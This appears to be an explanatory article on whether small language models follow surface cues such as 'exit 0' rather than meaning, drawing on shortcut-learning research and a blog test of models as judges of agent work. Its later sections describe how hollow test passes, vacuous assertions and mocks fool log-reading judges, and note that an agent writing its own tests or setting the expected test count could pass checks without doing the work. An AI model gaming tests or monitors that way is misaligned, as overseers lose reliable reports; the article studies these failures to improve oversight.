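# When small language models follow surface cues that larger ones read past, and what this means for using weak models as judges

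## What does it mean for a model to read a surface cue instead of the meaning?

Developers use language models to check the work of other software, including other language models, often by asking a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. A model can answer correctly because its answer depends on what the text means, or because the text contains a word that usually goes with the right answer. An observer can tell these apart from the model's answers only when the word suggests one answer and the meaning supports the other.

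Here are two short logs, both made up, of the kind a test program prints after checking a piece of software:

```
Running test suite: payments
42 tests collected, 42 passed
Finished in 3.1 s
exit 0
```

```
Running test suite: payments
no tests collected
Finished in 3.1 s
exit 0
```

The last line is the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, zero means that the program met no error, though real test tools differ in how they report an empty run. Suppose someone asks a model whether the payments code passed its tests. A model that relies on "exit 0" answers yes for both logs, while one that relies on the second line answers yes for the log with 42 tests and no for the empty run, because running no tests gives no evidence about the code.

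"Exit 0" is a surface cue, a word or pattern that usually goes with an answer but does not settle it. The deciding phrase, the part of the text that settles the answer, is "No tests collected". The empty run is a hollow pass, meaning that it reports success without testing anything relevant.

The claim is that small language models tend to rely on the cue, while larger ones tend to rely on the deciding phrase. Knowing what "small" measures helps in judging whether this is true.

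### Size and capability

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how these models process text. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; one common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention uses earlier parts of the text to change how the model represents a later word. The numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across very large amounts of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions,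 to give answers that human raters prefer and, in reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for using any text that improves its predictions, whether that text is a surface cue or the phrase that decides the meaning. If most logs that end in "exit 0" appear near text about success, a model predicts better by learning that association, and slightly better again by learning the exceptions.

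A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A modern model has billions of them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, defines capability as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Size and capability are easy to confuse because they rose together for years. According to the review, earlier progress came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in initial training, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. A small model can also gain ability through distillation, which means training on a large model's outputs.

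*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed separating the two with "capability density", meaning ability per parameter. On reasoning benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), this density doubles about every 3.5 months, according to the figure that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses. At that pace, a model released a year later needs roughly a tenth of the parameters for the same score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that factual recall does not follow this trend. Across 100 models with downloadable parameters, accuracy on factual questions rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. At a given size, it rose by 0.13 points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the reasoning trend would have predicted 1.29. So a small model from 2026 may well follow an argument better than a much larger one from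 2023, but still lack facts such as what a particular test tool prints when it finds nothing to run.

Most casual comparisons of small and large models are hard to interpret. If a small model is misled by "exit 0" and a large one is not, the cause could equally be size, newer data, better training or more time spent reasoning. A clean comparison uses a size ladder, which is a set of models from one family that differ in size and as little else as possible.

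### Shortcuts and minimal pairs

A rule like "answer yes if the log contains exit 0" is a shortcut. The standard definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), is a decision rule that performs well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. For text, a shortcut is a learned rule that follows a surface cue and fails when the cue doesn't match the meaning.

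In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. The training pictures gave no indication of which rule was intended, and a test on similar pictures could not have revealed which one the network had learned, since rules based on position, shape or even the number of white pixels would all score well. In a less artificial case, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal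 token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data alone would solve this, since large real-world datasets also contain systematic regularities.

A test can expose a shortcut by deliberately separating the cue from the meaning. A minimal pair does this with two inputs that differ only in the deciding phrase, so a judge that reads the phrase must answer them differently. The payments logs are a minimal pair, and a model that relies on "exit 0" gives the same answer for both, so it must get one wrong.

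In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test items from ten existing datasets. The edits kept the incidental features of the wording but usually changed the right answer. For example, changing "once" to "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. A model counted as consistent only if it got every version of an item right. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals, although the editors had not targeted any particular model's weaknesses.

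A failed pair proves that a model does not follow the intended rule at that point, but Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a passed pair proves much less, because nobody can write out every variant. A judge might get both payments logs right and still accept an empty run because it ends with "all checks green".

### What an accuracy score misses

A judge is a language model that grades or accepts another system's output, and a weak judge is less capable than the model whose work it checks. A judge can make a mistake by passing a bad output, called a false accept, or by turning down a good one, called a false reject.

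Take a judge that does nothing but follow the cue, and give it 100 logs that all contain "exit 0". In 95 of them the relevant tests ran and passed. The other five are hollow passes. The judge accepts all 100, so its accuracy is 95%, and it fails all five of the cases for which anyone would want a judge: five false accepts, no false rejects. Its accuracy on the good logs is 95 out of 95, and on the bad logs 0 out of 5. Balanced accuracy is the mean of those two figures:

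balanced accuracy = (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

A coin would do as well.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing between judges. Part of their case is the familiar point that on a lopsided test set a judge can score well by always giving the more common answer. The other part concerns what judges are for. Developers often use one to compare two systems by how frequently each does well. Write *x* for the true share of good outputs, *a* for the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *b* for the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The pass rate that the judge reports is then

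*y* = *a*·*x* + *b*·(1 − *x*)

A judge passes a fraction *a* of sound runs and a fraction *b* of hollow ones. If two systems' shares of sound runs differ by Δ*x*, their reported pass rates differ by (*a* − *b*)·Δ*x*, where *a* − *b* is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. A judge that follows the surface cue passes every run, so *a* and *b* are both 1 and the reported difference is zero. It gives a perfect pass rate both to a system with 95% sound runs and to one with 50%.

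One of their worked examples has two judges and 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts (of 83 bad responses) | 20 | 36 |
| False rejects (of 917 good responses) | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B has higher plain accuracy but lets through nearly twice as many violations as Judge A, which has higher balanced accuracy. Judge A also rejects 64 more sound responses, so whether to use it depends on how serious false rejections are. Balanced accuracy doesn't take this into account; it weights the two classes equally.

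Balanced accuracy also misses some shortcuts. The cue-follower scored 50% in the earlier example only because every bad log carried the cue. Suppose instead that the 100 logs include 60 sound runs, 35 open failures that end in "exit 1", and five hollow passes. The cue-follower is right on the sound runs and the open failures, so its accuracy is again 95%. Its accuracy on bad logs is now 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, which brings its balanced accuracy to about 94%, even though it still accepts every hollow pass. Detecting this requires an evaluator to score cases where the cue conflicts with the meaning separately, or to use minimal pairs, on which a pure cue-follower never gets both items right.

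In 2019 BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension, three points below the average for untrained people. Each item gave a claim and a reason and asked which of two further statements connected them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted the score and trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or reason. It still reached 71%. Much of the signal came from words such as "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two statements contained "not", and picking that statement gave the right answer 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that these words appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%.

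### Understanding as a claim about behaviour

For the purpose of checking work, a judge understands a log if its answers change correctly when the deciding phrase changes and the surface cues stay the same. This is a claim about behaviour that we can test.

Saying that a model reads a surface cue instead of the meaning leaves open whether language models understand anything in a fuller sense. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) described researchers as starkly divided on that question. One side holds that word prediction teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer also questioned whether tests with names like "reading comprehension" require any comprehension, which is a fair question after the BERT episode. Four years later, Keller and Eisenmann think it is too early to dismiss the possibility that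 models understand.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, with model-based accounts, on which it consists in having the right internal representations. It describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. Judged by test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, but only EQUATION succeeds when the time is missing from the table. The behavioural sense is ability-based, but it counts only performance on cases that a stored association cannot settle.

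Failures on such cases also need careful interpretation, because what looks like cue-following may not be. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Ullman on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 answered this correctly, but in many examples it failed to adjust when Ullman changed a detail, such as making the bag transparent. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors models make on these altered tasks went away once the text spelled out what the change implied, for instance that the person could see the contents. The models may have picked up the deciding word but missed its consequence. A small judge that accepts the empty payments run might likewise have picked up "no tests collected" without recognising that it voids the result. Whoever relies on the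 judge gets the same false accept either way, but the remedy may differ.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims are often made together, but any one of them can be true while the others are false. They are that small models follow surface cues, that large models do not, and that the ability to read past these cues appears abruptly at a certain size.

The easiest claim to establish is that a particular small model follows a particular surface cue, since a modest set of minimal pairs is enough to show it. The result may not hold for another cue, or for next year's model of the same size.

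It is much harder to show that large models do not follow surface cues, because minimal pairs can refute that claim but cannot confirm it. A better score from a bigger model is weak evidence on its own. In Niven and Kao's experiments, the larger version of BERT had a median score of 71%, against 65% for the smaller, and BERT relied less on the word "not" than the simpler models they tried. But the rebalanced items showed that the larger model had found subtler cues rather than outgrown its shortcut.

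Testing whether the change is sudden requires models of several sizes. A discontinuity is a change in behaviour between neighbouring sizes that is much larger than the trend on either side predicts. Comparing one small model with one large model cannot reveal it, because two points fit a steady slope and a single step equally well. The distinction matters to someone choosing a judge, because a step would give a size above which a given cue stops working, whereas a slope would mean only that larger models are less likely to follow the cue. Even with a full range of sizes, some scoring methods make a smooth improvement look like a jump.

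## What happens when a language model judges a test log?

The empty payments log pairs "no tests collected" with "exit 0", which doesn't match the exit codes of pytest, a popular program for running Python tests. Pytest collects tests by searching the project's files, then runs the ones it finds. Its *Exit codes* documentation page lists 0 for a run in which every test passed, 1 for a run with failures, and 5 for a run in which pytest collected no tests. Code 5 has the same meaning in the documentation for pytest 7.0 and 9.0.

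So a script that looks only at the exit code will catch an empty pytest run. With several other test runners it won't:

| Test runner | What it prints when no test runs | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| pytest | "no tests ran" | 5 |
| Python's unittest, up to Python 3.11 | "Ran 0 tests", then "OK" | 0 |
| Python's unittest, from Python 3.12 | "Ran 0 tests", then "NO TESTS RAN" | 5 |
| Rust's cargo test | "test result: ok. 0 passed; 0 failed" | 0 |
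| Go's go test, if a filter matches nothing | "ok", then "[no tests to run]" | 0 |
| Jest (JavaScript) | "No tests found, exiting with code 1" | 1 |
| Jest with the option to pass without tests | "No tests found, exiting with code 0" | 0 |

Rust, Go and older versions of unittest all print a word of success even when no tests ran. Rust's line is probably the hardest for a judge that follows surface cues, since it contains both "ok" and "passed" and only a zero shows that nothing ran. But rejecting every log with such a line would be a mistake. Cargo, Rust's build tool, prints a separate result for each group of tests, and a healthy project often has an empty group, for example because nobody put testable examples in its documentation, so a judge has to add up the tests across all the groups.

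An empty run is not always an error either. A company may keep dozens of packages in one repository and run the same test command on all of them, including a new package that has no tests yet. This is why Jest has its option, and why the pytest documentation suggests a plugin for changing the exit code of empty runs.

The log can also record an exit code other than the test runner's. Developers often save a log by piping the output into a second program, as in `pytest | tee test.log`. By default, the shell then returns the exit code of `tee`, which is 0 if it wrote the file successfully. Bash's `pipefail` setting prevents this. Some scripts add `|| true` to the test command so that a failure doesn't stop the steps after it, which turns every exit code into 0. Either practice can produce a log like the payments one, where pytest finds no tests and the last line is "exit 0".

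In such a log, "exit 0" shows that the last command finished without an error. It is a surface cue only when the judge is asked whether the code passed its tests. A developer who asks "did this succeed?" could mean either, and may then blame the model for answering the wrong question.

### A small test with one empty run

In the blog series *Agent Determinism Illusions* (July 2026), the product engineer zxpmail tested language models as inspectors of work done by AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. The inspectors had to tell real work from garbage, which included a duck, a lone full stop, a TODO note and a test log that read "exit 0, 0 passed (no tests collected)". According to a discussion between zxpmail and a reader, the weaker models accepted this log and the strongest one rejected it.

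The developer posted overall scores for three models in a comment. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true accuracies that are consistent with a result and work reasonably well for small samples.

| Judge | Correct answers out of 24 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 11 | 46% | 28–65% |
| Qwen-Max | 14 | 58% | 39–76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 83% | 64–93% |

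The intervals are wide, but the models presumably judged the same 24 outputs, so comparing their answers output by output can tell us more about their differences than the intervals do. DeepSeek-V3 got nine more right than GLM-4.6. How surprising that is depends on how often GLM-4.6 was right where DeepSeek-V3 was wrong, which was at most four times. Even if it was four, the probability of a gap this large between two equally good models is about 5%, according to McNemar's exact test, a standard test for paired answers. For Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, the probability is between 3% and 18%. So DeepSeek-V3 was probably a better judge than GLM-4.6 on outputs like these, but its lead over Qwen-Max may be luck.

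These results are weak evidence about test logs, because the set seems to have contained only one. If a judge gets a single log right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on such logs runs from 21% to 100%. If it gets the log wrong, the interval runs from 0% to 79%, which mostly overlaps the first. A second run with slightly different wording could easily have reversed the result.

The developer also inferred too much from the accuracy figure, writing that 83% accuracy means nearly 17 of every 100 automated passes are wrong. Accuracy is measured over all outputs, including rejects, so it doesn't show what share of the passes are wrong. If all four of DeepSeek-V3's mistakes were false rejects, none of its passes was wrong.

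### Did the strong model read the log?

The post *I tested 3 models as AI agent quality inspectors* claims in its subtitle that stronger models reject more valid work. Later discussions of the post report a 75% false-reject rate for the strongest model, meaning it rejected three quarters of the good outputs.

When a judge rejects the log of an empty run, that is very weak evidence that it read the log. Suppose a judge that reads "no tests collected" always rejects the log. A judge that rejects three in four outputs regardless of their content would reject it with probability 0.75. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 4 to 3 in favour of the judge having read the message rather than simply being severe.

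Likewise, accepting the log doesn't show that a weak model relied on "exit 0", since some judges accept nearly everything. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre of the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge that accepts this much would probably pass an empty run even if "exit 0" were missing.

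Two logs that differ only in whether they contain "42 passed" or "no tests collected" would separate these explanations, because a severe judge would reject both and an agreeable one would accept both. A further version without "exit 0" would show whether that cue makes the difference. An experiment with a few dozen such logs from different test runners would take little work and be far more informative than the original one.

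The judge's severity may have come from its instructions. The same reader suspected the requirement that an output "must clearly demonstrate" that it met the task, because a model that cannot tell whether the output did so will then reject it. That seems plausible, and if so, the 75% depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a milder prompt could give quite a different rate.

### The weak models were not small

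The three models come from different companies, so they aren't a series that differs only in size, and none of them is small. GLM-4.6, from Zhipu AI, has about 355 billion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and uses about 37 billion. Alibaba has sold several models under the name Qwen-Max and says that one of them, Qwen3-Max, has more than a trillion parameters. If the test used that version, the largest model came second.

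Release dates don't explain the order either. DeepSeek-V3 first came out in December 2024, nine months before GLM-4.6, but GLM-4.6 scored much lower. However, DeepSeek kept updating V3 under the same name during 2025. If the scores reflect a real difference, it is between particular models on a particular set of outputs. The scores don't support the idea that small models follow surface cues and large ones don't.

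### Conflicting accounts

It is also unclear which models the developer tested. In the comment with the scores, the developer named GLM-4.6, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, and presented DeepSeek-V3 as the strong one. In another comment, the developer attributed the 75% false-reject rate to GLM-5.2 and said it came from the second part of the series, which is the three-model test. GLM-5.2 is not one of the three models named, though it would count as a strong model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at its release in June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

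The 75% could still belong to DeepSeek-V3, but only if the test set had an unusual makeup. A judge with 20 right answers out of 24 makes four mistakes, so it could reject 75% of the valid outputs only if there were exactly four of them, of which it rejected three, and 20 pieces of garbage. The developer's comments describe only four pieces of garbage. It seems more likely that the developer tested more than one group of models, or that one of the comments is mistaken. zxpmail described the test as covering three "model tiers", which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

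Later in the series, zxpmail published *I Fabricated a Claim About LLM Judges*, a post about a follow-up experiment with 600 test calls. The fabricated claim was probably that judges have a verified blind spot for "directional" errors, where an output is on the right topic but has the opposite meaning. The developer withdrew the blind-spot claim in a comment, writing that no data had supported it and that a later attempt at the experiment was not good enough to publish.

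The withdrawal does not mention the scores or the empty run. But the developer had made a very similar statement alongside the scores, that DeepSeek-V3 caught the blatant garbage and its remaining mistakes were all directional. Without that statement, nobody can tell what those four mistakes were. The test is best treated as an anecdote that suggests a good experiment.

### Should a model judge this at all?

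One reader thought that the developer had drawn the wrong lesson from the empty run. A short program can determine from the summary line whether any tests ran, so the check doesn't require a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. On this view, the weak models failed because the developer had sent them a question that should have gone to ordinary code.

The reader proposed that code should check everything mechanical, such as whether any tests were collected, and that a model should judge only the rest, such as whether a draft is good enough. This would also limit the damage from a strict judge, because it would wrongly reject only ambiguous outputs.

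The developer agreed. The pipeline's existing preliminary check looked only at whether the files existed, so the empty run reached the model. The developer planned to add a step that extracts such facts before any model sees the output, and noted that simple checks on length and content would also have caught the other three pieces of garbage (the duck, the full stop and the TODO note). The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, likewise recommends code for deterministic failures and a model as judge for subjective cases.

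The objection seems right as practical advice. A program that reads the count will give the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. It takes some work to write because test runners differ so much. For pytest, the exit code is enough if no wrapper has replaced it, but for Rust the program must add up the results of all groups. A team that uses one or two test runners can write the program in an afternoon. This is harder for a company that accepts logs from hundreds of projects. Such a company may be tempted to use a language model because it can read a format that nobody wrote a rule for.

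Someone also has to decide how many tests should have run. Requiring more than zero tests catches an empty run, but not a run in which only one of 42 tests ran because of a filter. If the agent whose work is under review can set the expected number, it can set it too low. The developer solved this by keeping the expected number in a separate file that the agent cannot change.

The objection that a program could have answered the question is less convincing as an explanation, because it doesn't explain why one model answered correctly and another did not. The empty run is a good test of reading because the right answer is so easy to establish. If a judge misses "no tests collected" when the phrase is in the log, a developer has reason to worry that it may also miss phrases that are just as decisive but that no program looks for.

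The reader and the developer also discussed which kind of mistake is worse. When a judge wrongly rejects an agent's work, the agent usually tries again, which uses up computation and can start a loop. The developer had seen up to three retries, which took about three times the computation of a single pass, and considered counting a false reject as three to five times as bad as a false accept. That weighting may suit a drafting tool whose output a person will read anyway. For payments software that goes live once the judge accepts it, a false accept could easily do more harm.

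### Hollow passes that the log does not reveal

Counting tests helps only if the tests check something. Here are two made-up Python tests for a function that refunds an order:

```
def test_refund_exists():
    pass  # to be written

def test_refund_amount():
    amount = refund(order=17)
    assert amount == amount
```

Pytest reports "2 passed" and returns 0. `test_refund_exists` is a placeholder that never calls the refund function. `test_refund_amount` does call it and would fail if it crashed. But the test's assertion (the condition that must hold for the test to pass) compares the amount with itself, so it holds whether the function refunds 40 euros or 4,000. Programmers call such an assertion vacuous.

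A less obvious version uses a mock, which is a stand-in for part of a program. Mocks are often useful, for example to keep a test from charging a real credit card. But if the test replaces the refund function itself with a mock that returns 40, and then checks that the result is 40, it tests only the mock. Skipped tests are easier to spot. If a developer marks all 42 tests to be skipped, pytest still exits with code 0 because it collected them, but its summary reads "42 skipped".

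The placeholder, the vacuous assertion and the misused mock leave no phrase in the log that reveals the problem, so the log can match that of a sound run word for word. No judge of any size can tell the faulty run from the sound one using the log alone, and neither can a program that counts tests. This matters most when an agent writes both the code and its tests, because it can then meet a requirement for passing tests without testing anything.

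To catch these cases, a judge needs to see the tests themselves, and preferably the requirement they are meant to check. This is harder than finding a phrase in a log, and extra computation doesn't reliably help. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) had models judge test coverage. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 improved but the open-weight models got worse on every measure. The cost per thousand evaluations ranged from $0.45 to $78.96.

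Ordinary code can also do some of this work. A developer can break the refund function on purpose, for instance by making it return twice the right amount, and rerun the tests. Both of the tests above would still pass.

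## Which surface cues mislead small models, and when do larger ones stop following them?

Language researchers have tested models on sets of up to tens of thousands of sentences in which a surface cue can conflict with the meaning. The model size at which models stop following the cue differs greatly between these sets, and in several, training matters as much as size.

### Word overlap

A text that contains every word of a claim usually supports it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS in which this cue is misleading in half the cases. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

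They took BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, and fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model further on one task. The training data was MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. BERT-base got 84% of MNLI's own test items right. On the 30,000 items of HANS, it nearly always answered that the first sentence entails the second:

| Surface cue | Right when the cue fits | Right when the cue misleads |
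|---|---|---|
| The first sentence contains all the words of the second | 95% | 16% |
| The second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first | 99% | 4% |
| The second sentence is a complete clause of the first | 98% | 16% |

On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, it scored 0%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the cue pointed to the right answer or the wrong one, so word overlap probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

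MNLI had few examples that could teach BERT a better rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in it where complete overlap went with entailment, and only 261 where it did not. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, BERT scored close to 100%. It could still learn a new shortcut. In one run, they left out the passive sentences that entail their active counterparts and kept the ones that don't. BERT-base then scored 0% on the omitted kind, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence never entails the active one.

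So a model of this size can pass HANS if its training data contains enough exceptions. With ordinary MNLI data, size makes a large difference, as Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found when they fine-tuned several sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model with a very similar design. They did this once with a widely used training program and once with their own:

| Model | Parameters | HANS accuracy, common program | HANS accuracy, own program |
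|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50% | 50% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 51% | 52% |
| BERT-small | 29 million | 50% | 51% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 51% | 52% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54% | 69% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 72% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80% | 82% |

A model that always answers "entails" scores 50%, and BERT models with up to 42 million parameters did little better. The gain at the next size, BERT-base, differed by 15 points depending on the training program. Other published results for BERT-base range from 50% to 62.5%.

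Size is also confounded with training here. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with little more than a third of the parameters, but it had about ten times as much training text. ALBERT-base, another BERT variant, scored 67% and 69% with only 11 million parameters. It reuses one set of parameters in all its layers, so it does far more computation than a typical model with that many parameters.

The length of fine-tuning matters too. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested models after one pass through MNLI and again after six, using the part of HANS where the shared words can be in any order. The last column gives the balanced accuracy:

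| Model | Passes | Right when the cue fits | Right when the cue misleads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97% | 4% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62% | 44% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91% | 28% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 83% | 68% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99% | 10% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98% | 77% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 100% | 92% | 96% |

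With longer training, BERT-base became more likely to answer "no" without getting much better at telling when "no" was right. Its accuracy rose from 4% to 44% on the misleading items but fell by almost as much on the other items, so its balanced accuracy stayed close to chance. Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the cue as the difference between these two scores, which makes the change look like a large improvement. BERT-large and both RoBERTa models did improve.

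The apparent effect of size shrinks with longer training. RoBERTa-large is 72 points ahead of RoBERTa-base on the misleading items after one pass through the training data, and 16 points ahead after six. The smaller model mostly needed more training, but someone who compared the two after one pass would conclude that it could not stop relying on word overlap.

Bandel and colleagues also tested the same cue in other tasks. In one, models had to decide whether two questions mean the same, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" After six passes through the training data, RoBERTa-large got only 24% of the misleading items right, and RoBERTa-base 22%. The best model, at 42%, was ELECTRA-large, another model of the same generation. In a further task, models had to decide whether a passage answers a question that reuses its words. ELECTRA improved with size,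 from 33% at about 14 million parameters to 55% at 110 million and 72% at 355 million. When Bandel and colleagues trained models to mark the answer in the passage, instead of only saying whether it held one, ELECTRA's scores after six passes rose to 56%, 60% and 78%, and RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, reached 67%.

RoBERTa-large therefore relied on word overlap in one task but not in another. A developer can't assume that a judge that ignores a cue in one kind of text will also ignore it in test logs.

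Even a model that does fairly well on HANS can return to the cue when it is unsure. Bhargava and colleagues took sentence pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words, leaving the text readable to people. Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell by 29 points for BERT and 8 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 and 12. Both models answered "entails" more often, even though the inserted characters had reduced the number of matching words. A judge with the same tendency would accept logs more often when they were hard to read.

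### HANS with later and much larger models

*UNMASK* (2026) retested BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning and found it no more reliable than in earlier tests. The model scored 52% on HANS overall and about 10% on the overlap items where the cue misleads. The second score varied by about 10 points either way between runs.

The evidence is less clear for much larger models. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison by Si and colleagues in which GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, performed about as well on HANS as RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI. If that comparison is right, having several hundred times as many parameters improved performance on HANS very little.

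Large models can also do the task without fine-tuning, from a few solved examples in the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) tested a 530-billion-parameter model this way. Performance depended on the amount of training text as well as on model size. The model also did clearly better when the solved examples came from the same kind of sentences as the test, so a HANS score partly reflects how closely the prompt's examples match the test.

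Word overlap may still raise recent models' scores. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models did better on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences shared more words.

### Negation

The meaning of "No tests collected" depends on the word "no", so the most relevant question for test logs is whether models take account of negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with sentences that had a word missing. BERT learned to fill in missing words during pretraining, so the test needed no fine-tuning. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___".

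They made about 43,000 negated sentences and counted how often a model's first choice stayed the same after they added the negation. The facts came from several sources:

| Facts | BERT-base (110 million) | BERT-large (340 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense, such as what birds can do | 35% | 31% |
| Facts from a question-answering dataset | 43% | 42% |
| Wikidata facts where many subjects can share an answer | 52% | 45% |
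| Places of birth | 11% | 20% |

Tripling the model's size reduced the repetition by a few percentage points in most cases but increased it for places of birth. These percentages aren't error rates, because a repeated answer can be correct. For example, BERT might name the wrong city as a person's birthplace and then name it again after "was not born in". The models also had no way to decline to answer. But the examples leave little doubt that BERT often ignored "not". It completed "A beagle is not a type of ___" with "dog".

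Kassner and Schütze then tested whether BERT-base could learn negation. They trained it from scratch to predict missing words in an artificial language of sentences such as "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad", with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The model memorised the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right. After fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it got 100% of the new ones right. The artificial language was very simple, so this is weak evidence about negation in real text. But it shows that 110 million parameters are enough to represent the difference that "not" makes, and that predicting missing words was a poor way to teach it.

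A second experiment put a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model answered "talk". A log that contains "passed" poses a similar problem, since in both cases a word makes one answer more likely without having any bearing on which answer is correct. When the added word was a wrong answer that BERT-large had already ranked highly, the model lost between 30% and 100% of its correct answers, depending on the source of the facts. Putting twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between the added word and the question reduced the effect for most sources, but the losses still ranged from 28% to 99%. Random words caused smaller losses. The experiment included only one size of BERT, so it can't show whether size helps.

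These models date from 2018 and 2019, and modern models of the same size have had far more training. The results are still useful because they separate the effect of training from the effect of size. The same model, BERT-base, failed on negation after one kind of training and succeeded after another.

### Familiar wording

Larger models remember more text, which can make some surface cues stronger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Entrants submitted a dataset along with results for GPT-3 models of several sizes.

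One of the winning tasks used famous quotations. An item might ask for a sentence that ends in "heavy" and begin it with "Absence makes the heart grow". Anyone who knows the proverb will think of "fonder", but a small model that has never memorised it has no tendency to complete it that way. In another task, the prompt asks for a series that alternates between two symbols but ends unexpectedly, then supplies "A, B, A, B, A". The correct continuation is "A", but the pattern suggests "B".

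A third task inserted negation into multiple-choice questions. A model that ignores "not" answers the original question instead. Larger models answer the original question correctly more often, so if they also ignore "not", they can get the negated version wrong more often. Accuracy on negated questions might therefore fall with model size before it rises.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) concludes from the prize datasets that models can use extra capacity to follow unhelpful rules, such as imitating undesirable patterns or relying on misleading signals. This contradicts the claim that only small models follow surface cues.

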